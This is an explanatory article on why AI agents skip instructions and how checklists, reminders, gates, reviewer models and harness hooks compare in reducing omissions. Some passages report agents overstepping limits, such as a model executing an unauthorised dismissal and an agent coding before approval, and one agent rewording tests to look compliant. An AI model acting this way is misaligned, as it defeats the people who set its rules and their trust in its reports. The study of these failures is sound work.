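# Checklists, reminders and prohibitions in AI agents' prompts, and whether they stop agents from skipping instructions

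## What does it mean for an agent to neglect an instruction, and how often does it happen?

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching files, sending messages, changing records or running programs, and that continues through many steps until the task seems finished. Developers steer agents mainly with written instructions, and agents often skip some of them. The common remedy is to add more text, such as a checklist to go through before replying, a reminder, a condition to meet before acting, or a ban. It is hard to judge whether the added text reduces failures or only moves them elsewhere without a definition of failure and a baseline failure rate.

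### The agent and its instructions

Suppose an agent handles refund requests for an online shop. It must verify the customer's identity before discussing an order, check the request against the refund rule, which allows no refunds more than 30 days after delivery, and log the case before closing it.

The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the prompt, runs the tools the model calls, such as an order lookup or a refund command, and feeds the results back. At each step the model works only from its context window, the limited stretch of text it can process at once. By the tenth step, that window holds the instructions, the conversation and many tool results.

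The shop's rules would normally sit in the system prompt, which the developer writes and the harness puts before the conversation. Coding agents usually get further standing rules from a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of a session. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) lists six places where a coding agent receives instructions: the system prompt, the project's files, the harness's built-in text, tool descriptions, descriptions of reusable skills, and the user's current request. Different people write these texts.

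### Neglect and its neighbours

An agent neglects an instruction when it fails to act on one that was available to it, with no attack involved. For example, a refund agent with a logging rule in its system prompt neglects that rule if it looks up the order, refunds and thanks the customer, and closes the case without writing a log entry, even though nothing prevented it from writing one.

Some failures look like neglect but have other causes. If the agent counts the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date, it has misunderstood the rule. If the refund rule is in a policy document that the agent never opened, the agent had no rule to follow. This also happens in RepoComplianceBench, a test of coding agents on software projects' policies about AI contributions. But if the system prompt had told the agent to read the policy first, skipping that step would itself be neglect. If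 a customer hides text in a message to trick the agent into paying out, the failure is prompt injection, a security problem.

Contradictory instructions are a separate case, because the agent has to break one of them. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OCTOBENCH*, built 32 coding tasks, each with exactly one pair of contradictory instructions. When the user's request contradicted the project's documentation, all eight models they tested usually followed the user, in 67% to 96% of cases depending on the model. Repeating the project's rule in a checklist would not settle which instruction should take priority.

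In records of actual runs, neglect is hard to tell from other kinds of failure. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 20,726 failures by coding agents into types. The largest group, 38.2%, were rules the agent seemed not to have noticed. In another 21.9% the agent seemed to have put another aim ahead of the rule, and in 14.5% it complied only partly. Misunderstanding accounted for about 13% and lack of ability for 5.2%. By these labels, most failures look like neglect. But the model guessed the labels afterwards from the text of the rule and a grader's reasoning, and Zhu and colleagues caution against treating them as causes.

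Compliance can also be ambiguous, since an agent may follow a rule only because it would have behaved that way anyway. Huang and colleagues tried to measure this by running tasks with a rule withheld to see what models do by default, and used existing human-reviewed labels where that evidence was missing. They then scored 12 models separately on the rules that go against the default. Every model did worse on those, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. The size of the gap is uncertain, because a language model decided most of the verdicts and a different judge agreed with it only 62% of the time in a small sample. The direction seems more reliable, because all 12 models still showed a gap on the verdicts that code alone decided, where it averaged 13 points.

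### Omissions, wrongful actions and two kinds of checklist

A requirement is a rule that tells the agent to do or include something, and a prohibition is a rule that tells it not to do something. Breaking a requirement usually produces an omission, meaning a required step or item is missing, such as the absent log entry. Breaking a prohibition produces a wrongful action, such as refunding an order from last year.

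One lapse can cause both an omission and a wrongful action. For example, an agent that skips the identity check may go on to give the customer's address to a stranger. A remedy can also cause an error shift, in which one kind of failure falls while another rises. A new checklist might make the refund agent log every case but also make it turn away customers with valid claims. If the shop counted only log entries, the checklist would look as if it had only helped.

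Omissions are the more common error in coding work, probably because agents are given more requirements than prohibitions. Huang and colleagues recorded 8,440 failures, of which 77.1% involved rules that demand an action or set a minimum. Such rules far outnumbered prohibitions and upper limits in their tasks, and agents failed them only slightly more often (23.8% versus 20.8%).

The word "checklist" has two meanings in this literature. A pre-response checklist is a list in the model's prompt that the model must go through before it sends a reply or takes an action. A grader's checklist is a list that evaluators apply to the record of a finished run, usually without showing it to the agent. For the refund agent, a grader's item might be "Did the agent confirm the customer's identity before it mentioned any order details?" Ding and colleagues produced 7,098 grader's items by having a language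 model draft them from sample runs and people review the drafts. An agent's score on a grader's checklist measures how much the agent missed, but doesn't show whether it would have missed less with a pre-response checklist.

### Counting one rule at a time, or all of them

Evaluators report both per-rule compliance, the share of individual rules that agents follow, and all-rules compliance, the share of tasks in which the agent follows every rule. All-rules compliance is always the stricter measure, and it falls quickly as the number of rules grows.

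Suppose the refund agent follows each rule 95% of the time, and that missing one rule doesn't change its chance of missing another. It would then follow all three original rules in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of cases. With 10 rules, this falls to about 60%, and with 20 rules, to about 36%. To follow all 20 rules in 95% of cases, the agent would need to follow each one about 99.7% of the time.

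The right measure depends on the work. Under all-rules compliance, a missing line in a report fails a case just as a leaked address does, which is too harsh for many purposes. Per-rule compliance can be too lenient, because the rate can look reassuring even when almost every case breaks at least one rule. In a bank or a hospital, one skipped control may be enough to spoil the whole job.

### How often agents fail

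*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents at full scale in a situation close to the refund agent's. Its 65 office tasks are set in ten fictional companies, in fields such as insurance, medical billing and human resources. In each task the agent gets a short request, a set of files, simulated services such as email and chat, and a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages that governs what it may do. The rules differ from task to task, so a model cannot answer from memory of another handbook.

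Code then checks the final state of the files and services against 824 criteria, about 13 per task. Roughly 72% of the criteria check that a required result is present, and the rest check that nothing forbidden happened. In one task, the agent must add three interviews to a calendar that already holds 283 events, and the grader checks that the calendar ends up with exactly 286.

The best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every criterion in 36.2% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model from any other developer, did so in 23.5%. Many trials failed on only one criterion. Claude Opus 4.8 met every criterion in 21.9% of trials and missed at most one in about 46%.

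These scores date from July 2026. The top score was 21.9% a month earlier, and newer models may well have changed it again. Two of those newer models have scores on *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of legal work from Surge AI, which also made the handbook tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 26.5%. But *DAYJOB* tests whether an agent can work out what a client needs, which is a different skill from following a written policy.

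In the failed runs that Panavas and colleagues read, neglect can look like a conflict between instructions. In one task, the handbook allowed a dismissal only with written authorization from one of two named people. A different person, a vice president, emailed an order for an immediate dismissal, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every trial they examined. In one of those trials, the model searched for the authorization, found none and still went ahead. Neglect is the better description because the handbook had already settled whose order counted.

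In another task, lab results had to be no more than six months old, and the result on file was a day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash never opened it, so it wrongly sent the request to the insurer. Claude Opus 4.8 failed a finance task because it reasoned wrongly about the facts. It tried to apply the rule and looked up who had approved an expense, but mistook a junior analyst for the financial controller. Panavas and colleagues don't report how many failures were of each type. The best model failed 63.8% of trials, so its rate of neglect in these tasks is lower than that, by an unknown amount.

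Coding agents also follow single rules more often than whole lists. Zhu and colleagues gave agents 358 programming tasks with explicit rules on how to do the work, such as which files to leave alone, which tests to run and what to report at the end. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline harness, followed 70.1% of the individual rules but followed every rule in only 19.0% of tasks. Rules that required one step before another, like the refund agent's rule to verify before discussing, were especially hard, and agents followed them 46.7% of the time on average.

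The 19.0% is probably somewhat too low to reflect how well the agent behaved. Some tasks deliberately included two conflicting rules and stated which took priority. An agent that correctly broke the lower-priority rule still lost its perfect score. Five engineers who reviewed a sample also judged about 6% of the rules impossible to follow without blocking the task. With roughly eight rules per task, almost two in five tasks would contain at least one such rule if they were distributed at random.

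In two other benchmarks, models also followed most instructions but usually not all of them. Ding and colleagues tested eight models from late 2025 on 217 coding tasks with about 33 checks each. The models passed 80% to 86% of the checks, but passed every check in only 10% to 28% of tasks. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in longer sessions, in which a user adds and changes requirements over about seven turns. The models met 60.6% to 80.4% of the rules on average, but met every rule in only 1.1% to 12.7% of turns. Performance also fell as the sessions went on. The best model, GLM-5.2, met every rule in 27.6% of first and second turns but only 2.6% of ninth and tenth turns.

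These figures let us check whether slips are independent of one another, as the 95% example assumes. The fourth column below shows the per-rule figure raised to the power of the average number of rules in a list.

| Source | Average number of rules | Per-rule compliance, best agent | All-rules compliance if slips were independent | All-rules compliance measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 7.9 per task | 70.1% | 6% | 19.0% |
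| Ding and colleagues | 32.7 per task | 85.6% | 0.6% | 28.1% |
| Wen and colleagues | 13.0 per turn | 80.4% | 6% | 12.7% |

The agents completed whole lists much more often than they would have if failures on individual checks were independent. This is partly because lists vary in length and short ones are easier to complete, and partly because Ding and colleagues left out checks that a given run never triggered. The rest of the difference is presumably because failures cluster, with several in some tasks and none in others. Multiplying the success rates of individual checks helps explain why longer lists are harder to complete, but it predicts the actual completion rate poorly.

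Evidence from real projects suggests that neglect also clusters by instruction. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected context files from public software projects and compared their instructions with the changes that three coding agents (GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex) later made to those projects. Average compliance across the 2,053 instructions they could check was 59.8%, but few instructions were close to that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant change and 37.3% in none.

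Some of this split comes from thin data, because about a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant change to check. But even among instructions with five or more, 86% were at one extreme or the other. Faulty measurement is the more serious worry. Voria and colleagues had a language model write a small test program for each instruction, and when they inspected 94 of these programs, only 71% tested what the instruction required. A typical fault was to insist on a file name that the instruction gave only as an example. A program with that fault would fail almost every change and count a well-followed rule as one that agents "never" follow. Many programs also erred in the other direction, by reporting compliance when they found nothing to check. Given these errors, the 37.3% is best read as a rough figure.

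The method also can't show whether an agent took a step that leaves no evidence in the finished files. Voria and colleagues therefore had to exclude an instruction to run a code checker before finishing. This limitation matters for checklists because people tend to put steps of this kind on them, such as the refund agent's identity check.

None of these researchers ran the same agent on the same tasks with and without a pre-response checklist, a reminder or an added prohibition, so their results don't show which remedy a developer should choose, or whether any would help. Ding and colleagues came closest to testing a remedy, in a side experiment. They took runs in which a model had failed some checks, added the list of failures to the user's request and had the model try again. All-rules compliance rose by 7 to 17 points across four models. They compared only the first try with the corrected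 one, so it is unclear how much of the gain would have come from a second attempt alone. The list also came from a judge that had already found the mistakes, whereas someone who writes a checklist in advance has to guess which rules the agent will miss.

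## How are checklists, gates and prohibitions built into an assistant?

If the refund agent keeps skipping its identity check, the shop's developer can respond in at least seven ways, most of which only change what the model reads. The table lists them roughly in order of how much they leave to the model. Only a reviewing model or blocking code can stop an action that the agent has already chosen.

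| Device | Where the text sits | When the agent reads it | Who judges compliance | If the agent ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rule | System prompt or context file | At every step | The agent | Nothing happens |
| Reminder | Beside the newest message or tool result | At the next step | The agent | Nothing happens |
| Pre-response checklist | Questions in the prompt, answers in the agent's output | Just before it replies or acts | The agent, in writing | The harness can detect a missing list, but not a false answer |
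| Task list | A list that the agent keeps through a tool | As it works through the task | The agent | Items stay open, but the agent can still finish |
| Prompt gate | System prompt or a tool's description | At every step, though it applies to one action | The agent | The action goes ahead |
| Reviewing model | A separate prompt | The agent sees only the verdict | A second model | The harness returns the draft or refuses the action |
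| Enforcement gate | Code in the harness | The agent sees only the refusal | Code | The action doesn't happen |

### Standing rules

The shop's system prompt might contain this:

> Verify the customer's identity before you discuss an order. Never refund an order more than 30 days after delivery. Log the case before you close it.

The harness sends this text to the model at every step, but newer material accumulates between the rule and the point where it applies. Nobody marks the instructions as done, and if the agent refunds an order from last year, the shop may find out only from its accounts.

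The 30-day rule is a prohibition, and prohibitions are awkward to track. An agent can finish an identity check and move on, but it has to obey the ban on late refunds until the case ends.

Several coding agents now accept the same context files. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) announced that Copilot's agent would read AGENTS.md alongside CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assembles its rules once, when it starts. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it collects files from the project's top folder down to its working folder, joins them into one text, and stops adding files when the total reaches a limit, which is 32 KiB by default.

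Anthropic's Claude Code also joins its files together and delivers them as a user message after the system prompt. Anthropic describes them as "context, not enforced configuration".

When files conflict, OpenAI says that those nearer the working folder override earlier ones because they come later in the prompt, while Anthropic warns that the model may follow either rule. The mechanism looks much the same in both products, since the model receives both rules and no code chooses between them. OpenAI's "override" therefore describes how it expects the model to behave. Codex does have one true override, a file named AGENTS.override.md, which replaces the AGENTS.md in the same folder before the model receives either.

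A rule in a file may also never reach the model. Claude Code loads some rules only when the agent opens a file they apply to. Rewording an unloaded rule won't help, so Anthropic tells developers to check what the harness loaded before looking for vague wording, contradictions or an overlong file.

### Reminders

A reminder brings a rule closer to the point where the agent must act on it. The simplest kind repeats the same sentence with every message. A more useful kind reports the state of the case, which the harness can work out from its own records:

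> No identity check has succeeded in this conversation. The case log is empty.

Claude Code and Codex can both add such text through hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as when a user's message arrives, just before a tool call or at the end of a turn. Claude Code labels a hook's text as a system reminder and inserts it into the conversation where the hook ran. The model reads the text on the next request, but the user doesn't see it as a chat message.

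Anthropic advises developers to write these reminders as facts rather than commands. Text that looks like an order from outside the conversation can trigger the model's defences against prompt injection, and the model may then show the text to the user instead of treating it as context. The factual wording above is therefore safer than "STOP. Verify identity now." The model may also miss part of a very long reminder. If a hook produces more than 10,000 characters, Claude Code saves the text in a file and shows the model a preview of up to 2,000 characters, without an instruction to open the file.

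Reminders can also restore instructions lost during long sessions. When the context window fills up, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which Anthropic calls compaction, and the summary can omit instructions. Claude Code then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk. But according to Anthropic, rules tied to particular files or subfolders are summarised with the rest of the conversation and return only when the agent next accesses a matching file. Developers can restore chosen text with a hook that runs after each compaction. Anthropic's example is a reminder about which commands a project uses.

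The refund agent would still have the rules in its system prompt after the chat was summarized. But if a supervisor joined a long chat and wrote "Don't offer this customer store credit," the agent would lose that instruction unless the summary included it.

### Checklists before a reply

A pre-response checklist makes the agent write something down before it answers. The shop's version might begin like this:

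> Before each reply, answer every question below in writing and name the tool result that supports your answer. If you don't know, write "unknown" and find out before you go on.

Say a customer writes on 20 November to ask for a refund on a kettle. The agent runs the identity check, looks up the order and fills in the list, which the harness hides from the customer:

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
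|---|---|---|
| Did the customer pass the identity check? | Yes | The check returned a match |
| What is the delivery date? | 14 October | Order lookup |
| Is today within 30 days of delivery? | No, 37 days | Today is 20 November |
| Does the case log have an entry? | No | Nothing written yet |
| What comes next? | Decline the refund, then log the case before closing it | The refund rule and the logging rule |

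The list splits "check the request against the refund rule" into separate items. It specifies the delivery date, so the agent is less likely to count from the order date. It also rewrites the prohibition on late refunds as a question the agent has to answer, which gives the agent a definite moment to apply it.

The order matters because a language model writes text piece by piece, using what it has already written as input for what comes next. When the agent writes its reply, "No, 37 days" is already in its context. If the agent wrote the same list after the reply, the list could record a mistake but couldn't prevent it unless the agent then revised the reply.

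Parlant's *Enforcement & Explainability* describes a framework for conversational agents that builds such lists into its prompts and calls them "attentive reasoning queries". Parlant says they are meant to make the model attend to points it might otherwise overlook and to leave a record that developers can inspect when something goes wrong. In its example, a customer wants to return a sweater. The model writes down whether the rule about returns applies and why. It then splits the required action into getting the order details and helping with the return, and notes that it has done neither. Parlant acknowledges that this writing takes extra computation.

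The software company AnnaSoft (2026), in *If unsure, ask. Never guess*, is concerned instead that people give incomplete instructions and the model guesses the rest. It proposes a checklist on which the model can answer "unknown", which stops the action and sends the question to the user. In one example, a user asks an agent to fix a login error, and the agent finds no criteria for testing the fix, so it marks that item unknown and asks. The action's provider and the user write the checklist's questions, and the model may only work out which answers it already has.

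The "unknown" option seems useful because an agent that can answer only yes or no may guess. But the option could also replace one kind of error with another. A refund agent that stops at every unknown item may make fewer wrong payments but bother customers with questions it could have answered from the order record.

Mike Dolan, a developer who uses Claude Code, recommends a simpler form in which the agent prints a table and marks each step DONE or MISSING. He argues in *I Wrote 500 Lines of Rules for Claude Code* that the visible output makes the model check each item and lets the user spot a gap. But none of this works unless the model starts the list. Dolan reports that his agent ignored a seven-step start-up checklist in three sessions and went straight to answering his question. This is one user's experience, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

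A harness can require the list in a fixed format and reject a reply that leaves a field empty. The format alone doesn't show whether the agent ran the identity check or only wrote that it did.

### Task lists

A task list lasts for the whole job, and the agent usually writes the items itself. Anthropic says that the model in Claude Code creates a list for most work of three or more steps but may skip it for short requests. The model marks each item as in progress and later as completed. Anthropic's *Todo Lists* describes the lists as a way to organise complex work and show users its progress, which is a more modest aim than making the agent obey rules.

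The refund agent might write this list for itself:

> 1. Check identity: completed
> 2. Look up the order: completed
> 3. Tell the customer the decision: in progress

If the agent then completes the third item, the list looks finished, even though the agent never wrote an entry in the case log. Because the agent wrote the list, any rule it overlooked at the start is missing from the list too. The shop can reduce this risk by supplying the items itself, including "log the case".

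The harness can just show the list to the model, tell the model to follow it, or refuse steps that the list doesn't yet allow. Claude Code has a hook that runs when the agent marks a task as completed. A script can use this hook to send the agent back to work, so the agent no longer decides alone whether a task is done.

### Prompt gates

A prompt gate ties a condition to one action:

> Do not issue a refund until the customer has passed the identity check in this conversation.

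The shop could put this sentence in the system prompt or in the description of the refund tool, which the model also receives. Putting it in the tool description keeps the condition next to the refund command. Either way, the model decides whether the customer has passed the check, and the command still runs if the model is wrong or ignores the condition.

Dolan set a gate of this kind in his context file, which told the agent never to write code until he said "GO" and named a specific step. He reports that the agent broke the rule in four sessions, and that bold type, capital letters and a list of past violations helped only marginally. He then added a hook that detects phrases like "thoughts?" without a "GO" and inserts a reminder to present the plan and wait. He reports no violations since adding the hook.

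The hook Dolan describes for this rule only adds text, although he calls this enforcement. The agent could still write code, so by the definitions used here he just added a reminder to a prompt gate. His count comes from his own sessions and appears in an article that promotes his software. He also changed several things over the same period. The reminder may well have helped, but the count can't show by how much.

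Others use "enforcement" just as loosely. AnnaSoft calls its checklist "structural enforcement logic" but proposes to control agents with rules instead of code. Parlant also calls its method enforcement, although it is a way of writing prompts. A developer choosing between such products should ask whether the refund would still go through if the model ignored the text. If so, the product may make compliance more likely but doesn't enforce it.

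### A second model as reviewer

A reviewing model gets its own prompt and looks at the agent's work before the harness lets it through. The shop's reviewer might receive the conversation, the tool results and the draft reply, with this instruction:

> Did an identity check succeed before the draft mentioned any order details? Answer yes or no, and name the tool result that proves it.

The refund agent doesn't need to see this prompt. If the reviewer answers no, the harness returns the draft with the reason, and the agent has to try again. The reviewer only has to answer one narrow question instead of handling the whole case, as the agent does. The review adds a model call to every reply, and the reviewer can also make mistakes.

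Claude Code offers two versions. One makes a single call to a Claude model (by default, a small Haiku model), which returns a yes or no based on the information the hook passes to it. The other, which Anthropic labels experimental, starts a separate agent that can open files and use tools to verify the claim. The difference would matter to the shop, because a reviewer that sees only the draft can't check the delivery date. Codex's settings accept both kinds of hook, but according to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex skips them and runs only ordinary scripts.

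A reviewer that runs at the end of a turn can stop the agent from finishing only a limited number of times. Claude Code overrides an end-of-turn hook that has blocked eight times in a row without progress, unless the developer raises the limit. This prevents endless loops, but it also means that an agent that keeps failing the check can eventually stop with the work unfinished.

Wes Nishio, whose company GitAuto runs an agent that writes software tests, describes a loop of this kind in *Our Agent Had the Checklist and Ignored It*. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had a 41-item quality checklist in its system prompt, and a second model judged its tests against the same checklist. The second model kept rejecting the tests over the same three categories: adversarial inputs, security and error handling. Over nine rounds of changes, the agent mostly reworded existing tests and never added one in any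 of those categories.

Nishio's account suggests that poor feedback caused the problem, though he blames laziness. The rejection message said only that the quality gate had failed, so the agent had to guess which items were at fault. No new test could have satisfied one of the three objections, because the reviewer had mistaken a harmless function for a security hole. GitAuto now names the failed items and gives the reasons. It also uses the same model for the agent and the reviewer, since the earlier reviewer was weaker than the agent, and it accepts the work after three failures without progress. Nishio gives no figures for how the new version performs.

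### Code that blocks the action

An enforcement gate moves the decision out of the models altogether. In Claude Code, the usual form is a hook that runs before a tool call, and the shop could build its refund check the same way:

1. The agent calls the refund command.
2. The harness holds the call and passes the command's name and details to a script.
3. The script looks in the shop's records for a successful identity check and compares the delivery date with today's date.
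4. If either test fails, the script returns a refusal with a reason, and the harness cancels the call.
5. The agent receives the reason and carries on from there.

The reason might read:

> Refund blocked: no successful identity check for this customer. Run the check, then try again.

The agent still gets a written instruction, but only after the harness has stopped the action. If the script neither blocks nor approves the action, the harness's normal permission rules still apply. Codex has a similar hook, which OpenAI calls a guardrail because Codex can often do the same work through another tool. Anthropic warns that a script that crashes or times out usually lets the action through by default, so blocking hooks need careful setup.

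Gates of this kind work better against wrongful actions than against omissions. The harness can intercept the tool call that issues a refund, but a missing log entry produces no call to intercept. The shop can instead check for the entry at a later step, by blocking the agent from closing the case until the log has one. The rule against discussing an order before the identity check is harder to enforce, because the agent can break it in an ordinary sentence to the customer. To catch this, the harness has to inspect each reply before sending it, and a script can recognise an address more easily than a hint about what someone bought.

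Anthropic recommends context files for a project's ordinary ways of working, and permissions or hooks for anything that must never happen. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to Codex, also separates enforceable settings from written guidance on behaviour and style. At the shop, the 30-day limit could be written in code, because the harness can read the delivery date and count the days since then. A rule such as "offer a goodwill refund when the customer has been treated unfairly" would have to stay in the prompt, perhaps with a second model to review the decision.

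## Does making a model check a list before it replies reduce what it leaves out?

When a rule has to stay in the prompt, the most direct way to get the model to apply it is a checklist that the model goes through before it replies. Most researchers who have compared models with and without some kind of list found fewer omissions with one. The gains are usually moderate, and it is often hard to tell whether they come from the list itself or from the extra text and computation that came with it.

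### Questions in a fixed format

*Attentive Reasoning Queries* (Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz, March 2025) tests the question lists that Parlant builds into its prompts. The model has to return a structured record whose field names are questions. It answers them in order before filling in the field for its decision or reply.

The model uses one of these lists to decide whether a rule applies at a given moment. Suppose the rule is to check the stock when a customer asks for a drink. The model copies out the condition and explains whether it holds. It then copies out the action, notes whether it has already taken it, and scores the rule's relevance from 1 to 10. It also notes whether the action is a one-off or a continuous duty. Karov and colleagues generally treat prohibitions as continuous, so the model can't mark one as done just because an earlier reply obeyed it.

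One study ran 87 scenarios five times each on versions of GPT-4o. In 22 scenarios the model only had to pick the rules that applied, and in the other 65 it also had to choose tools and write the reply. The pass rate was 81.5% with no written reasoning, 86.1% with free-form reasoning and 90.2% when the model answered a list of questions before replying.

The difference between free-form reasoning and fixed questions is therefore about four points, or between three and four scenarios out of 87. Karov and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They work for the company that develops Parlant, and they wrote the questions to target failures they already knew about. They say future tests should use scenarios that weren't used to develop the questions, which suggests that some of these 87 were.

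In most of the scenarios that passed only with the questions, the agent had to either decide whether to follow a rule again after following it once or avoid offering a service that the business didn't have. The questions therefore seem to have helped prevent wrong actions as well as omissions. But Karov and colleagues don't describe any scenarios that passed only with free-form reasoning, so the questions could also have caused a few failures that the totals don't show.

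The versions also differed in their examples and in how much the model wrote. The prompt with the questions included worked examples of how to answer them, while the other two prompts showed only finished outputs. To produce a reply, the model used 596 tokens (pieces of words) with the questions, 330 with free-form reasoning and 54 with no reasoning.

Picking the applicable rules was an exception, because the questions took fewer tokens than free-form reasoning (289 against 405) and the model still did slightly better (84.2% against 80.9%). This is the best sign in the study that the questions do something that longer reasoning doesn't, but with 22 scenarios, the difference amounts to less than one scenario.

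### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose the shop adds a checklist to its refund agent and the agent then misses fewer steps. To tell whether the list caused the improvement, the shop would need to compare the agent with a control, an otherwise identical version without the list.

Both versions must have the same rules. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared short, raw prompts with prompts improved by a checklist. Replies to the raw prompts scored 5.67 out of 8, and replies to the improved ones scored 7.50. But a person used that checklist to write the prompt. The raw version of one task was "Plan a vacation in Europe", and the improved version added details such as a budget and food preferences. The models had more information, so the gain doesn't show that a checklist helps a model act on instructions it already has. The refund test would have the same flaw if its checklist specified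 the delivery date while the control's rule included only "30 days".

A checklist must also be compared with neutral text of the same length in the same place, because even irrelevant text can change what a model leaves out. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave models everyday questions that involved a hidden risk. Adding three irrelevant lines about the user raised the share of answers that left out a critical fact from 16% to 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but hardly changed it for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Reply length matters too, because a longer reply has room for more of the required items whether or not a list prompted them.

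Finally, a fair comparison gives both versions the same amount of computation. A model that fills in a list writes more before it answers, and some methods call the model several times. The control should therefore get an equal amount of free-form reasoning or an equal number of attempts. Ding and colleagues had no such control when they gave models a second try.

Even with a fair control, the shop would have to count wrongful refusals as well as missed steps, or it could overlook a shift from one kind of error to the other.

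### Room to think, with and without a list

Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (2025), published in the same month as the Parlant study, is a useful comparison because it covers reasoning both with and without a list of things to check. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *The "think" tool* that the tool "does nothing at all"; it only records what the model writes into it.

Anthropic tested its "think" tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. On airline tasks, the success rate rose from 0.370 to 0.570 when the model had both the tool and a prompt on how to use it. The prompt was in effect a pre-response checklist. It told the model to list the specific rules that applied to the request before taking any action or replying after a tool result, and it gave examples of suitable reasoning.

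The table in the post gives slightly different scores, 0.584 with the tool and prompt and 0.332 for the baseline, and adds a score of 0.404 for the tool without the prompt. About 70% of the gain therefore appeared only when the model also had the prompt. The model also succeeded in all five attempts at a task more often, 34% of the time with the tool and prompt compared with 10% for the baseline. But Anthropic didn't test the prompt without the tool, or separate the list from the examples, so it isn't clear which part caused the improvement.

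On retail tasks, where the policy is simpler, the tool alone raised the score only from 0.783 to 0.812. Anthropic also found no benefit for simple instructions with few constraints. In December 2025, Anthropic began recommending extended thinking instead of the tool in most cases. With extended thinking, the model reasons before it starts its response.

Later results for the tool alone are worse. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, made five models use the tool before every step in three service settings. The success rate fell in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and setting and rose in the other five. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 73.3% to 65.5% on retail tasks but rose from 44.0% to 52.0% on airline tasks.

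Li and colleagues argue that agents can reason privately without telling customers what they need to know. In one retail task, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order, but the shop's system could cancel only whole orders. Without the tool, the agent explained this and the customer kept the order. With the tool, the agent asked for a reason for the cancellation without explaining this, and the omission led the customer to confirm the wrong action.

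The researchers then added an instruction to tell the customer about the current situation, limits, options and consequences before asking for a decision. With the tool, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 52.3% to 57.6%, close to the 57.8% it had with neither the tool nor the instruction. DeepSeek-V3.1 recovered only part of its loss. Without the tool, the instruction added 2.8 percentage points for GPT-4o and 0.2 for DeepSeek-V3.1, so its benefit came mostly from offsetting the harm done by enforced thinking.

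Li and colleagues also ran a control for length. They took failed runs, rewrote the agent's message shortly before its first change to the database, and replayed the rest of the conversation. The agent corrected a wrong first change in 11.7% of cases when they added the missing information, against 6.1% when they only made the message wordier. But almost the same share of whole runs then succeeded, 20.3% with the added information and 19.0% with the wordier message. Without the control, the added information would have seemed to explain all of these successes, but some probably happened just because the agent got a second try.

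### Telling the model what the reply must contain

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, tested a checklist for the reply itself. Eight models worked on simulated research and business projects and reported back to the person who had requested the work. A reply failed if that person couldn't understand it from what they had seen, if it didn't answer the request, or if it was in the wrong language. A language model judged the replies, and its judgments matched the majority of five human annotators on 82% of 300 replies.

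The researchers picked 256 points at which an agent had to report. They kept the work up to each point fixed and had the agent write its reply in six different ways.

| How the agent wrote the reply | Failure rate | Reduction from default (95% interval) | Errors and omissions per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.52 | | 1.41 |
| With a notice that the user hasn't seen the work | 0.50 | 0.027 (−0.052 to 0.112) | 1.34 |
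| With a list of requirements | 0.43 | 0.098 (0.030 to 0.168) | 1.07 |
| In a new conversation, from the full record of the work | 0.47 | 0.051 (−0.004 to 0.109) | 1.37 |
| In a new conversation, from a list of results | 0.49 | 0.031 (−0.020 to 0.081) | 1.45 |
| In a new conversation, from the full record, with the list of requirements | 0.42 | 0.102 (0.023 to 0.181) | 1.16 |

The list of requirements repeated the notice, then told the agent to answer the latest message first. After that, the agent had to say what it had done, what the result was, what came next and where the user could check the evidence. It also had to define any name the user hadn't seen. The agent didn't have to write out answers to these points, so the list demanded less of it than Parlant's questions do. The list also works partly as a reminder because it appears just before the reply.

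Only the two versions with the list were clearly better than the default. Moving the list to a separate pass in a new conversation changed the failure rate by 0.004, with an interval from −0.069 to 0.075. The list seems to have helped without a second call, though the interval is too wide to rule out a modest benefit from the separate pass.

Omissions fell from 0.68 to 0.54 per reply. Factual errors also fell, from 0.73 to 0.53, so the agents don't seem to have made things up to fill the required slots. These counts are less certain than the failure rates, because the human annotators never saw the record of the work and so couldn't check the counts.

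The list's advantage over the notice could come from its content, its position or both, because the notice was short and sat in the system prompt, while the list was longer and came right before the reply. Results also varied by model. The failure rate fell from 0.72 to 0.53 for Claude Opus 5 but rose from 0.53 to 0.59 for MiniMax M3, a rise of only two replies out of 32.

Jiang and colleagues had already sorted the failures in these same projects into types, and the items on the list match those types. A developer who hasn't studied an agent's failures would probably write a less useful list.

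In another test, an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, wrote 16 replies at each of 100 points by default, and 16 more in a new conversation with the list. By default, at least one of the 16 replies was usable at 81% of the points. With the list and a new conversation, four replies were enough to reach 84%. Together, the list and the new conversation helped more than generating four times as many replies, although someone still has to pick out the usable one.

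A second model can also apply the list to a finished draft. When DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote the default replies under the same requirements, with access to the full record, the failure rate dropped to 0.36. Omissions fell only to 0.59 per reply, compared with 0.54 when the original agent had the list from the start. The rewrites were easier to use, but they don't seem to have restored more of the missing content.

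### Admitting a gap instead of filling it

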